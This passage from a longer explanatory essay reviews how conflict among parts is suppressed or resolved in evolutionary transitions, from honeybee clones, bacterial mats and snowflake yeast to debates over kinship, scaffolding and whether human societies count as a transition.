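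The host colonies can defend themselves. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, put 50 young workers of the Cape clone into each of four colonies, removed the survivors, and then repeated the introduction. The clones' average daily losses rose from 19.7% the first time to 39.4% the second. Cape workers need about 6.5 days to become fertile. If the daily loss rates stayed constant, about 24% of the intruders would survive that long on first exposure and about 4% on the second.

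This is a large improvement, but the four colonies were small, and even a few survivors can destroy a colony. The clone was still spreading in 2022, despite anything individual colonies had learned.

### Can conflict dissolve a collective altogether?

Cancer can kill an organism, but its species remains multicellular. Patten's *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality* raises a more radical possibility, developed with coauthors, that internal conflict could undo an evolutionary transition. In such a "major reversion", the collective would stop being an individual and become a compromise among competing parts.

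Patten proposes two measures of how far a collective is from this point. Trait unity measures how similar the parts' optimal values for a trait are, and fitness unity measures how much harm the differences could do. In flowering plants, for example, trait unity is low for pollen production, because pollen benefits the nuclear genes but not the mitochondria. Fitness unity depends on how many descendants the nuclear genes would lose if the plant made the amount of pollen that is best for the mitochondria. A collective can easily survive a complete conflict between its parts over a trait that makes little difference to either of them.

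The proposal is so far mostly theoretical. The closest experimental parallel is slime-mould strains that lost the ability to form fruiting bodies, but slime moulds have less multicellular organisation to lose than animals do. Some sweat bees have returned from small colonies to solitary life, though short summers may explain this better than conflict does.

Contagious tumours are a partial reversion to independent life. A cell line that once belonged to a Tasmanian devil now lives as a parasite and reproduces by itself, but it still depends on other devils' bodies. Bodies and colonies may be hard to dissolve because their parts can no longer live alone. If so, severe conflict is more likely to kill the collective than to make its parts independent.

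### Why some defences recovered

The flies could adapt much faster than the devils. At about ten generations a year, they had several hundred generations to silence the P element. Devils take about two years per generation, so they have had only about 20 generations in a similar 40 years. Meanwhile, their tumour accumulates new mutations every time its cells divide. Defences learned within a lifetime, like those of the bee colonies, can develop much faster, but each new colony may have to learn them again.

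Diversity among the defenders makes it more likely that some can resist. The devils had little diversity, but apparently enough to begin adapting. Diversity does not help much if all the defenders share a weakness. Honeybee colonies are genetically diverse, but they all depend on chemical signals to tell queens from workers, and the clone produces queen-like signals. Neumann and Pirk suggest that the clone's own uniformity could make the intruders easier for a colony to recognize.

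The flies recovered sooner even though all three cheaters came from outside the collectives they harmed. How easily a cheater can keep finding new hosts matters more than where it came from. Neumann and Hepburn point out that a parasite that kills its hosts quickly destroys its own food supply, so it can last only if it spreads efficiently. Beekeepers made it easy for the clone to spread when they moved hives to pollinate crops. Selection for resistance may also have been weak, because most South African honeybees are wild, while the clone spreads mainly through managed hives.

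Beekeepers had contained two small outbreaks earlier, in the 1980s. South Africa restricted the movement of bees between the two regions in 1993, but by then the clone was established in the north.

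## Did suppressing conflict bring the transitions about, or come afterwards?

Workers that eat other workers' eggs, cells that self-destruct and the silencing of transposable elements all protect collectives that already exist. These mechanisms may also have helped create the collectives, or the collectives may have formed without conflict and evolved the defences later. If policing united competitors in the past, it might do so again, but if it only improved groups that kinship had already united, the transitions are a weaker precedent for communities without kinship.

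### Boomsma's closed groups

Boomsma proposed that workers evolved only in families with a monogamous mother. His 2022 book, *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution*, extends the idea to all the major transitions. He argues that the transitions required close kinship in simple ancestors, and that reducing conflict in elaborate societies did not produce them.

The argument, which Bourke summarizes, depends on whether new genes can enter a group after its founding. In a closed group they cannot. A body is closed because all its cells descend from one fertilized egg. An insect colony is closed if a single pair founded it and none of their offspring mate with outsiders while staying in the nest. Boomsma calls open groups "societies" and claims that no major transition ever began in one. In a closed group, a transition proceeds as follows:

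1. Two partners commit to each other for life. They can be the genomes of an egg and a sperm, a queen and her mate, or a host cell and the bacterium inside it.
2. Among cells or insects, each potential helper is then as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring for as long as the group lasts. Both values are 1 in a clone and one half in a family.
3. The two values cancel in Hamilton's rule, so helping spreads if *b*/*c*, the number of extra siblings raised for each offspring given up, is above 1.
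4. If *b*/*c* stays above 1 for many generations, whole cohorts of offspring evolve into permanent helpers, such as body cells or workers that cannot mate.

Boomsma dates the transition to this last, irreversible step. Equal relatedness is necessary, and a lasting ratio above 1 is then sufficient. None of the steps requires policing. Honeybee workers began to eat one another's eggs only after their queens had evolved to mate with many males, by which time the colony had long been a unit. Boomsma also considers such later conflicts fairly harmless, because they affect how a collective divides its resources (between sons and daughters, for example) rather than how it acquires them.

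The theory predicts that colonies with permanent workers descend from simple families and never from open societies. Bourke says that evolutionary trees of insects give this some support, and *Multicellularity in animals* reports that sterile workers evolved only under strict monogamy.

### Bourke's reply

Bourke agrees that the first bodies had no conflict to resolve, but thinks that the first insect colonies did. Boomsma's condition covers a daughter's decision to help or leave, and she faces two other decisions before becoming a permanent worker. The table shows relatedness values for species such as termites, in which both sexes develop from fertilized eggs.

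| Decision | What the daughter compares | Is there a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Help her mother or leave | Siblings (1/2) with her own offspring (1/2) | No |
| Grow up as a worker or as a future queen | A sibling's offspring (1/4) with her own (1/2) | Yes, because the colony needs more workers than queens |
| Give up or keep the ability to replace the queen | Siblings (1/2) with her own offspring (1/2) | Yes, because the queen would get grandoffspring (1/4) instead of offspring (1/2), and the other workers nieces and nephews (1/4) instead of siblings (1/2) |

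In a clone every one of these values is 1, so none of the decisions causes a conflict.

The adults can often settle the second decision because they control the larvae's food. Replacing the queen is a harder problem. If all workers are equally likely to succeed a dead queen, each has a one-in-five chance in a colony of five workers and a one-in-5,000 chance in a colony of 5,000. The earliest colonies were small, and queens outlive their workers by less in small colonies than in large ones. Selection may therefore have favoured workers that kept the ability to mate, which would have delayed the final step in Boomsma's sequence until workers no longer had a realistic chance of replacing the queen.

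A replacement queen has to mate with an outsider, so this conflict can arise only in an open colony. Bourke sees no reason why the ancestors of today's colonies could not have been open. Females of many solitary wasps and bees mate while still attached to a nest. Workers of bumblebees and of the wasp group that includes hornets still have the organ in which queens store sperm, and ant workers have lost their ovaries in only a few scattered lineages. Bourke infers that workers may have lost their reproductive abilities gradually and that colonies may have closed as a result.

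The ovaries are weak evidence against Boomsma, because his definition requires only that workers can no longer mate. The sperm-storing organ is stronger evidence, although an organ can persist long after it has lost its use.

Bourke also doubts that *b*/*c* would stay above 1 for many generations by itself, since food and weather vary. Resolving conflict could help keep it there. A colony that wastes less effort on fighting raises more young and grows larger. As it grows, each worker's chance of becoming queen shrinks, so workers have less to fight over. Policing would then have helped make workers permanent.

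The later conflicts are sometimes harmful. In some bees and wasps, workers kill their own queen, and nothing equivalent happens in a body. Lineages whose colonies were destroyed by conflict are no longer there to study, so the surviving ones may make colony life seem more peaceful than it is.

Some open groups have also become highly integrated. Naked mole-rats and the Epiponini, a group of tropical wasps, have no permanently committed workers, and their colonies can take in new genes. But neither breeders nor helpers can raise young alone. They build and defend tunnels or nests together and recruit one another to food. By Boomsma's definition they have not gone through a major transition, but Bourke considers them close to single organisms.

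### Conflict that turned into agreement

Conflict could also come first and then disappear. Queens often influence whether their offspring become helpers. Termite queens release scents that stop others from becoming queens, and naked mole-rat workers respond more to pups' calls after eating the queen's faeces, which contain a hormone. This influence may have begun as manipulation, but workers today often seem to benefit genetically from helping.

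González-Forero and Peña (2021), in *Eusociality through conflict dissolution*, modelled how one could lead to the other. They count the loss in breeders rather than in offspring. A helper gives up her own place as a breeder, and since her relatedness to herself is 1, she needs more than two extra full siblings to make up for it. Her mother is equally related to all her offspring, so she benefits as soon as each helper adds more than one. Between one and two, their interests conflict. With invented figures, the conflict ends in this way:

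1. Each helper adds 1.5 siblings. The mother gains, but the daughter exchanges a value of 1 for 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so selection favours daughters that resist.
2. Resistance takes time to evolve, and meanwhile the mother has helpers. They protect her or her young, so she can lay more eggs without the usual loss of survival. Selection favours more fertile mothers.
3. Greater fertility makes each helper more useful. Once a helper adds 2.5 siblings, the daughter receives 1.25 in exchange for 1, and selection no longer favours resistance.

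In the simulations, resistance eliminated helping when the mother's fertility could not evolve. When it could, helping lasted, provided the mother became more fertile before resistance had spread too far. Her scent then became an honest signal that workers gained by obeying.

The model shows that conflict within a family need not prevent a transition, but it assumes that parents mate for life, so it does not show that a transition can begin without close kinship. Whether any real lineage followed the route in the model is unknown. Queens whose scents influence willing workers fit the model, but they would also fit Boomsma's account if the scents evolved later to regulate help that workers already gave voluntarily.

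The manipulation in this model leads to a stage where it is no longer needed, because a daughter in the last step gains by helping. Policing has to continue, since a honeybee colony whose workers stopped eating each other's eggs would soon have more egg-layers.

### Bacterial mats that reproduce through cheaters

Even a collective without internal conflict must reproduce before selection between collectives can improve it. *Design for an Individual* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Selection between collectives can explain why the parts of a body work together, but only once bodies exist and produce more bodies. Kinship does not entirely solve the problem, because it explains how much individuals cooperate with the relatives around them but not how relatives came to live together.

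Laboratory experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* offer some answers. The bacteria use up the oxygen in still broth, and mutants that produce a glue then form a mat at the surface, where they can reach air. Making glue takes resources, so cells in the mat that stop making it multiply faster than the others, and the mat eventually collapses.

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, made these cheaters the mat's means of reproduction. Each generation had three steps:

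1. A single type of glue-maker founded a mat, which had to stay intact for six days and produce some cheaters.
2. The researchers moved only the cheaters to fresh broth, where they had three days to produce new glue-makers by mutation.
3. The most common new glue-maker founded the next mat.

In a first trial, 120 separate lines all died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats did not produce enough cheaters in time. In the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. About five of the eight lines failed in each generation, but after ten generations every population still contained living lines. (On the rare occasions when all eight failed at once, the researchers restarted the population with a line from another.)

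Survival alone does not show that the lines had improved. If five in eight lines fail each generation and nobody replaces them, the expected number left after six generations is 120 × (3/8)⁶, or about 0.3. The first trial therefore ended roughly as it would have if the lines had never changed, and copying the survivors would have kept the populations going even if the lines had not improved.

Competition tests against a common reference strain are better evidence. Evolved lines left more offspring mats than ancestral lines did, although each of their mats contained fewer cells. In the most successful line, a mutation had damaged the repair of DNA copying errors, so errors became frequent in a run of seven identical DNA letters within a gene needed for glue. Gaining an extra letter turned the gene off and losing it turned the gene back on, which made the cheaters a regular stage in the life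 cycle, comparable to eggs and sperm.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers discarded the cheaters and started every phase with glue-makers. The evolved lines again left more offspring mats, but their mats also contained more cells, so faster or hardier cells could explain the whole improvement. Cheaters took longer to appear, so some way of suppressing them may have begun to evolve. Purging cheaters improved the existing mats, but the new life cycle evolved only in the experiment where cheaters had a function.

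Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, continued the most successful line for ten more generations, using 48 lineages in each of four treatments. Lineages that kept the genetic switch died out less often than lineages in which the researchers had repaired the mutation. In wider vials, where mats collapse more easily, all the surviving lineages without the switch descended from a single vial in the second generation. A new switch evolved among them through a different repair gene. But in ordinary vials, lineages that already had the switch became somewhat less fit over the ten generations, so selection between collectives did not keep improving fitness.

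### Snowflake yeast

Brewer's yeast can form groups that reproduce without a researcher's help. A single mutation stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers, so the cells grow into a branching cluster called snowflake yeast. As the cluster grows, strain between its cells increases until a branch breaks off and becomes a new cluster. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, this way of breaking up creates a single-cell bottleneck, so clusters usually consist of one clone. The yeast needs no adaptation against cheaters because the shape of the cluster already separates mutants from other cells.

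Researchers select for larger clusters by transferring only the fastest-sinking ones to fresh liquid. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes the longest such experiment, in which five populations went through 600 daily transfers and their clusters became about 20,000 times larger. Cells deep inside a cluster of that size should run short of food, but *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* found that the cells' metabolism makes the surrounding liquid flow, which brings in enough nutrients for clusters visible to the naked eye to keep growing exponentially.

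Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, tested whether competition between groups is enough to produce such changes. They evolved 20 yeast populations, selecting every day for fast growth and then for fast sinking. Some were snowflake yeast, whose clusters are clones, and others were yeast whose separate cells clump together. The clumping yeast improved mostly because its cells divided faster, and the snowflake yeast mostly because its clusters survived better. The same competition between groups shifted selection from cells to groups only in the clonal snowflake yeast.

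Simple groups evolve readily. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that in another yeast species, clusters appeared in all ten populations within about 70 generations of selection for sinking, although single-celled free riders persisted. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* describes single-celled algae that lived with a predator for about 750 generations. Two of the five populations with predators evolved many-celled groups, and none of the populations without predators did. In these experiments, cells in groups first had to do better than solitary cells, and competition between groups became important later.

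*Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* acknowledges that selecting yeast for sinking does not imitate any particular pressure in nature. The experiments show what clusters can evolve when larger ones always do better, but not how often that was true of the ancestors of animals or plants.

### Competition without contact

In nature, the environment may do what the researchers did with their vials. Suppose bacterial mats form around reeds in a pond, one to each reed. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat can settle on the empty reed. So mats leave "offspring" that resemble them, although they have not evolved any way of reproducing. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, call such an arrangement a scaffold.

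In the model, one cell lands on each patch of food. Its descendants multiply, use up the food and begin to die. Fast-growing mutants always outcompete slower cells on the same patch, but a patch full of fast growers runs out of food sooner. At the starting growth rate, the number of cells on a patch peaks after 16.5 units of time. At a fixed time, the survivors from all patches scatter, and a random sample colonizes new patches.

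If the cells scatter at time 10, while numbers are still rising, selection favours fast growth both within patches and between them. If they scatter at time 30, slow growers have more survivors and start more of the new patches. In 50 simulations of 200 rounds each, late scattering led to slower growth and increased the number of cells each patch sent out. Restraint evolved without policing because every patch started from a single cell, so slow growers could grow without faster rivals beside them.

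The patches in this model compete only by filling more of the empty places than others do, and they never fight or even meet. Selection between collectives therefore requires that some fail and others take their place, but not that they fight. Boomsma's account also includes this kind of selection, since *b*/*c* is above 1 only if families with helpers raise more young than families without them.

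*Design for an Individual* objects that the scaffolding theory has to assume the right surroundings existed, and that cells might evolve to undermine the arrangement, for instance by leaving their patch early. Black and colleagues say that if the scaffold disappeared, their patches would immediately lose the properties that allow selection to act on them.

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) models when a trait can outlast its scaffold. Each cell in the model either divides or leaves its patch. If genes fix a cell's chance of leaving, that chance evolves to suit the new conditions once the scaffold is gone, and the scaffold's effect is lost. If cells can respond to the number of neighbours, the trait may persist. This requires that both the old and the new behaviour be stable in ordinary surroundings,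 and that the scaffold make the old one unstable for long enough that the new one becomes established. Collectives could then originate in a few unusual places and spread to others where they could not have evolved.

Nearly all the experiments and models of scaffolding concern groups of relatives. *Individuality Through Ecology* suggests that in an egalitarian transition one partner could be the scaffold for another, as a host cell might be for the bacteria inside it, but this idea has been tested much less.

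### Do the parts really give up fitness?

Hammerschmidt and colleagues described their result as "fitness decoupling", a term from Michod's theory that fitness moves from the parts of a group to the whole. Their evolved mats left more offspring mats but contained fewer cells, so raising the fitness of mats seemed to lower the fitness of their cells.

Three members of the original team, Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and Paul Rainey, later co-wrote a critique of this interpretation, *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022). It points out that the experiment measured the two kinds of fitness over different periods, counting offspring mats after a whole life cycle but cells within a single mat.

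Which cells seem fitter depends on the period over which they are compared. Suppose an ancestral mat contains 1,000 cells and leaves one offspring mat per generation, while an evolved mat contains 800 cells and leaves 1.5 offspring mats. Within a single mat, the ancestral cells seem fitter. After ten generations, though, the ancestral line has one mat with 1,000 cells, and the evolved line has about 58 mats with a total of 46,000 cells. In the evolved line, the number of cells and the number of mats both grow by half every generation. Bourrat and colleagues prove that cells and groups must have the same long-term growth rate whenever the mix of group sizes settles into a stable pattern.

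The cells in a successful collective grow more slowly for a time, but their lineage leaves more descendants than it would have otherwise. Cheating is still a problem, because a mutant can gain an advantage within one mat before the mat collapses.

Bourrat and colleagues propose a different sign that a transition is under way: a collective escapes a trade-off that its parts could not escape alone. For example, cyanobacteria use sunlight to make sugar, which releases oxygen, but oxygen damages the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen from the air. A single cell cannot do both at once, but in some many-celled species different cells do the two tasks.

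### Why the parts cannot go back

Dividing the work in this way also makes the parts dependent on one another. If a partner reliably supplies a nutrient, a unit can lose the genes for making it without immediate harm, and may even save energy. After several such losses, the unit can no longer live alone. Wilmsen and Kost describe this loss of independence as a hallmark of parts that divide essential functions among themselves.

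Returning to life alone can become difficult for a part even if it has lost nothing essential. Cells in snowflake yeast evolved a longer shape, which lets more of them fit into a cluster but would be a disadvantage outside it. Suppose conditions change so that living alone gives a cell 5% more offspring, but its adaptations to group life give it 10% fewer if it leaves. A mutant that leaves the cluster then has 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many offspring as the cells that stay, so selection removes it. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* compares such adaptations to a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. The algae that evolved groups under predation kept forming them for four years in the laboratory after the predators had gone, although nobody has shown that a ratchet was the reason.

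The ratchet toward dependence can operate without policing, and it changes the forms conflict can take. A worker insect that can no longer mate cannot found her own colony or replace the queen, so she can pass on her genes only through the colony or by laying unfertilized eggs. But dependence does not prevent cheating. Cancer cells need the body as much as healthy cells do, and selfish mutants still arise among mitochondria more than a billion years after mitochondria lost the ability to live alone.

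Nor does dependence always lead to a transition. Wilmsen and Kost note that viruses depend completely on their hosts but evolve separately from them.

### How much is agreed

Boomsma and Bourke agree that the first bodies were clones without internal conflict, that lifelong monogamy made it much easier for permanent workers to evolve, and that egg policing in honeybees came after their colonies had formed. They still disagree, partly about when a transition ends. Boomsma considers it over once helpers are irreversibly committed, and treats anything later as elaboration. Bourke considers it complete only when the collective is as unified as it will become, so resolving later conflicts is part of the transition.

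Boomsma and Bourke also disagree about whether the ancestors of today's ant, bee and termite colonies were ever open. Better family trees could settle this, particularly if they showed a lineage in which permanent workers evolved from helpers that could still mate. For now, the evidence favours Boomsma on how transitions among relatives began and Bourke on how much conflict still had to be overcome.

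This debate leaves out most of what we would need to know about unrelated partners. A host cell and its bacteria lack the equal relatedness that makes helping worthwhile whenever *b*/*c* is above 1. Inheritance from one parent later limited conflict among mitochondria, but nobody knows how much conflict existed when the partnership began, or what limited it then.

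## Have human societies gone through such a transition?

Human societies are the closest known case of unrelated members with different values suppressing competition among themselves. Most people in a large city are strangers, so kinship cannot explain why they rarely rob or kill each other. But a major transition also requires members to stop reproducing independently.

### Bands that restrained the strong

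In some monkey groups, the most powerful members police the others. Krakauer, Page and Flack studied a captive group of pigtailed macaques with 48 mature members in *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* (2011). Three males specialized in breaking up fights. They had roughly 8 to 24 times the average power of the others, measured by how widely the group agreed that an individual could use force successfully. The most powerful male met no aggression in any of his 104 interventions. This fits Frank's finding that the strong do most of the policing because they lose the least by it.

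In many hunter-gatherer bands, the weaker members instead join together to control the strong. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" in 1993. A man who tries to give orders may be able to defeat any one of his companions, but not all of them together. They can mock him, ignore him, move away or, in extreme cases, kill him.

Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, describe related customs that keep wealth equal, such as pressure to share and sanctions against accumulating property. They argue that such norms arose between 700,000 and 40,000 years ago and suppressed competition, especially among men for mates. People could then move peacefully between groups and take ideas with them, which helped each generation build on what earlier ones had learned.

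The evidence is indirect. Men and women became more similar in size during this period, as one would expect if men fought less over mates. Control of fire also spread widely from about 400,000 years ago, which suggests that separate populations learned from one another. But social norms leave few traces, and today's hunter-gatherers may not live as their distant ancestors did.

Townsend and colleagues suggest that human groups were perhaps becoming "egalitarian organisms", whose members cooperate closely without being close kin, until private property reversed the trend. Once people could store food or own fields and salmon runs, some accumulated much more than others, and wealthier men could have more children. Between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, the diversity of Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, fell sharply. By one genetic measure, the breeding population of women was up to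 17 times that of men. Competition between clans descended through the male line could also have produced this pattern, so fathers did not necessarily have 17 partners each.

If this history is right, humans suppressed competition for a very long time and then largely stopped. Mitochondria could not reverse their transition because they had lost the ability to live alone.

### Institutions as enforcement

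Members of a small band can watch one another, but a large society needs institutions. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, define institutions as sets of interacting rules, and a rule as a guideline for behaviour that a community knows and enforces. Simon Powers, Carel van Schaik and Laurent Lehmann argued in 2016 that institutions brought about a major transition to large-scale societies, because they can make cooperation benefit each individual who cooperates. For example, if a thief gains 10 but has a 30% chance of paying a fine of 50, theft loses 5 on average, so even someone who cares nothing for the victim does better by not stealing.

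Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, spent about ten years developing rules to prevent overfishing and fights, including randomly assigning fishing spots and regularly switching them. Random assignment works rather like fair meiosis, because nobody can improve their own chances at another's expense. The fishers dealt with violations in the coffee house, through social pressure and occasionally threats of violence.

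How much formal enforcement a group needs seems to depend on how closely its members live together. Singh and colleagues cite a 1954 comparison of two Israeli farming settlements of similar size and politics. In one, members lived and worked collectively, and public opinion was enough to keep order. In the other, most families ate and worked separately, and the settlement had to set up a judicial committee.

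### A test in Swiss cantons

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, asked whether Frank's policing model fits human societies. Switzerland suits such a test because each of its 26 cantons has its own police but all share a criminal code, and the federal government collects comparable data. Kümmerli used three measures:

- **Selfishness:** registered crimes per head, leaving out drug and traffic offences.
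- **Policing:** tax money spent on police per head.
- **Relatedness:** an index of similarity among citizens, which is higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller share of foreigners.

To calculate the index, Kümmerli first defined dissimilarity as

*d* = *w* log(*c*) + *f*

where *c* is the number of citizens, *f* is the proportion of foreigners, and *w* is a factor meant to give both equal weight. Similarity is then 1 − *d*/*d*ₘₐₓ, so the most dissimilar canton scores 0.

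Appenzell Innerrhoden, for example, had 15,700 people, 10% of them foreigners. It registered 27 crimes per 1,000 people and spent 242 Swiss francs per head on police. Geneva had 453,300 people, 39% of them foreigners. It registered 141 crimes per 1,000 people and spent 794 francs per head on police. The table gives the correlations across cantons.

| Prediction | Measures compared | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
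|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar citizens restrain themselves more | Similarity and crime, controlling for police spending | −0.56 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
| Similar citizens need less policing | Similarity and police spending | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Policing reduces crime | Police spending and crime | +0.77 | +0.74 | +0.70 |

Places with more crime tend to hire more police, which may explain why the last row appears to contradict the theory. Kümmerli therefore looked at changes between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 people in 16 cantons that increased police spending and rose by 1.8 per 1,000 in six that reduced it. The difference was statistically significant only in a test that assumed its direction in advance, but the correlation between changes in spending and changes in crime, −0.44, was just significant. Economists have generally found the same effect with better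 methods, such as studying crime after a terrorist attack changed where police were stationed.

Kümmerli concluded that the data fully supported all three predictions, but the result for police spending depends heavily on two cities. Without Geneva and Basel-Stadt, the correlation between police spending and similarity in the 2009 data weakens from −0.54 to about −0.2, which could easily be due to chance. Both cities lie on the border and attract commuters and visitors, who add to crime and police work but aren't counted in the population. The link between similarity and crime remains strong without the two cities, but it could still reflect other differences between towns and the countryside. It also doesn't show who committed the crimes.

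A deeper problem is that Frank's model depends on relatedness, not similarity. Relatedness among strangers is practically zero in a group as large as even the smallest canton, so the model gives no reason to expect differences between cantons. Kümmerli therefore has to assume either that people evolved to treat similarity as a sign of kinship or that they behave better where they expect to meet the same people again. The second explanation seems sufficient and does not require anything like kin selection.

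The Swiss police also differ from the police in Frank's model, who lose fitness by policing while others benefit. Citizens pay for the police through taxes, and the state punishes those who refuse. An institution can therefore sustain policing in a group of a million strangers, where natural selection would probably never favour individuals who gave up some of their own fitness to police others.

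### Whom do the rules serve?

Policing in Frank's model divides resources equally, but human enforcers can choose rules that give themselves more. Singh and colleagues call this self-interested enforcement. They assume that people can tell how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them, and use punishment, rewards or deception to encourage it. Because some people are better able to do this than others, they expect rules to favour those with the most power to enforce them.

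In the age of piracy, for example, merchant shipowners hired captains who could legally use force, and the rules on board favoured the captains. Pirates owned their ships jointly, and no law supported a captain who used force against them. The pirates adopted more democratic rules and shared their takings.

The enforcers' interests also matter. The Inca state required its subjects to provide labour, which enriched the king and the priests but also supported building projects and a postal service. Under Spanish rule, communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, and the revenue went to the Spanish crown. Both governments could enforce their demands, but the Spanish had less to gain from the welfare of the people they ruled.

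When power is roughly equal, people can agree on rules that benefit most of them. During the California Gold Rush, miners had no working courts, so they voted on rules to protect property and safety, and they punished offenders together.

Singh and colleagues chose most of their cases to illustrate the hypothesis, so the cases cannot show how often it holds. Researchers can also easily find, after the fact, somebody who benefits from a rule. Systematic comparisons are more convincing. In one study of 19 Polynesian societies, rules favoured chiefs more strongly where rulers had more power to use force.

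The main rival explanation is cultural group selection. Groups with useful rules may conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, so those rules spread even if nobody designed them for the common good. Singh and colleagues accept that this happens, but think it explains the spread of rules better than their origin. In ancient China, for example, Shang Yang's reforms in the state of Qin served a rising class of landlords against the old aristocracy. The reforms also mobilized resources for war, and Qin went on to conquer its rivals.

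Powerful people can also stop useful changes from spreading. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia resisted factories and railways, reportedly because he feared that workers gathered in cities would organize against him. A society that blocks such changes may eventually lose to competing groups, but its ruler can benefit for decades.

### Can culture make up for migration?

The biologist Stephen Stearns raised this question in his 2007 article *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition from Individual to Group?* One obstacle to such a transition is migration, which makes groups more alike. In the earlier example of two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, cooperation could spread because *rb* was 1.8, more than the cost of 1. If a random quarter of each group moves to the other before breeding, the shares become 65% and 35%. Relatedness then falls from 0.36 to 0.09 and *rb* falls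 to 0.45, less than the cost, so cooperation declines. Trade can also weaken selection between groups by making them depend on one another.

Waring and Wood (2021) argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* that culture can overcome this obstacle, because people often conform to the customs of those around them. If the migrants in the example learned to behave like their new neighbours, the groups would return to 80% and 20% cooperators, even though their genes had mixed. The groups could then continue to compete on the basis of their cultural differences.

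Culture also changes faster. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint of an article they published in 2025, compare the two kinds of inheritance with a formula that animal breeders use:

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*

Here Δ*Z* is the change in a trait per year, *S* is how far those who pass the trait on differ from the average, *h*² is the fraction of that difference that others inherit, and *G* is the time between generations. Suppose *S* is 10 and *h*² is one half. The trait changes by 0.2 a year if parents pass it to their children after 25 years, and by 5 a year if people can learn it and teach it to others within a year.

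Waring and Wood expect the transition to happen in three stages. First, people evolve genes that make them better at learning. Second, genes and culture evolve together, as when dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk. Finally, culture solves problems before genes can respond. Caesarean sections, for instance, save mothers and babies who would otherwise die in childbirth.

They propose two indices, both of which should approach 1 as the transition nears completion. The first takes the variation in people's traits that culture or genes explain and measures culture's share of it. If culture explains 30% of the variation and genes 20%, the index is 30/50, or 0.6. The second is the share of variation in individual fitness that lies between groups rather than within them. They estimate that humans have recently entered the third stage but are "a long way from completing" the transition.

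The fitness index is a poor measure of suppressed competition. If a famine halved the number of births in one country, more of the variation in fitness would lie between countries, even if people in each country competed as fiercely as before. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring also asks whether a person's genes or country matters more for "personal life outcomes". The country may well matter more for health and income, but doing better on these doesn't necessarily mean leaving more descendants, since people in rich countries tend to have fewer children.

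### Societies seldom have offspring

*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) measures the possible transition differently, by tracking the largest society at various times over the past 12,000 years. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands of about 25 to 40 people within larger tribes, and had only two to four occupations. The city of Uruk in Mesopotamia had about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak and more than ten occupations. China passed a billion people in 1982, and a current American list contains 5,412 occupations. Carmel argues that since the first city-states, almost nobody has been able to survive and raise children entirely without society.

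This is strong evidence that people have become more dependent on one another, but people still reproduce individually, so they do not meet West and colleagues' condition of mutual dependence. A modern couple may depend on thousands of others for food and hospital care, but their child is still their own offspring, not their society's.

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares humans with the parts of bodies and colonies:

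1. A cell belongs to one body, whereas a person can belong to a nation, a religion and an international company at the same time.
2. Societies mostly persist or grow, and seldom produce many daughter societies on which selection could act.
3. People can change occupation, whereas specialization in bodies usually changes a cell's structure.
4. Parts tend to become simpler as the larger individual evolves, but there is little evidence that humans have.

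Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers the lack of reproduction the most serious of these objections. Selection builds complex adaptations when many individuals reproduce and their offspring vary. An empire that doubles its territory has grown, but it has not produced two empires with differences for selection to act on. Societies do sometimes reproduce, as when Greek cities founded colonies around the Mediterranean, but this happens too rarely and slowly for selection to build complex adaptations as it does in animals.

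Defenders of a human transition have looked for a different unit. Dinah Davison and Michod proposed that the new individuals are groups of linked traditions, such as the skills needed to hunt large animals and process their meat. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions resemble traits more than individuals. This objection is persuasive. Even if Davison and Michod were right, a transition among traditions would not make people parts of a larger individual.

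*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), written by the editors of a journal issue on the subject, called the field "still largely speculative". Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Language and culture easily qualify if a major transition can be a new way of transmitting information, but humans have not gone through one if it requires a new higher-level individual. In Boomsma's terms, human groups are also open societies, since newcomers can join them and have children there.

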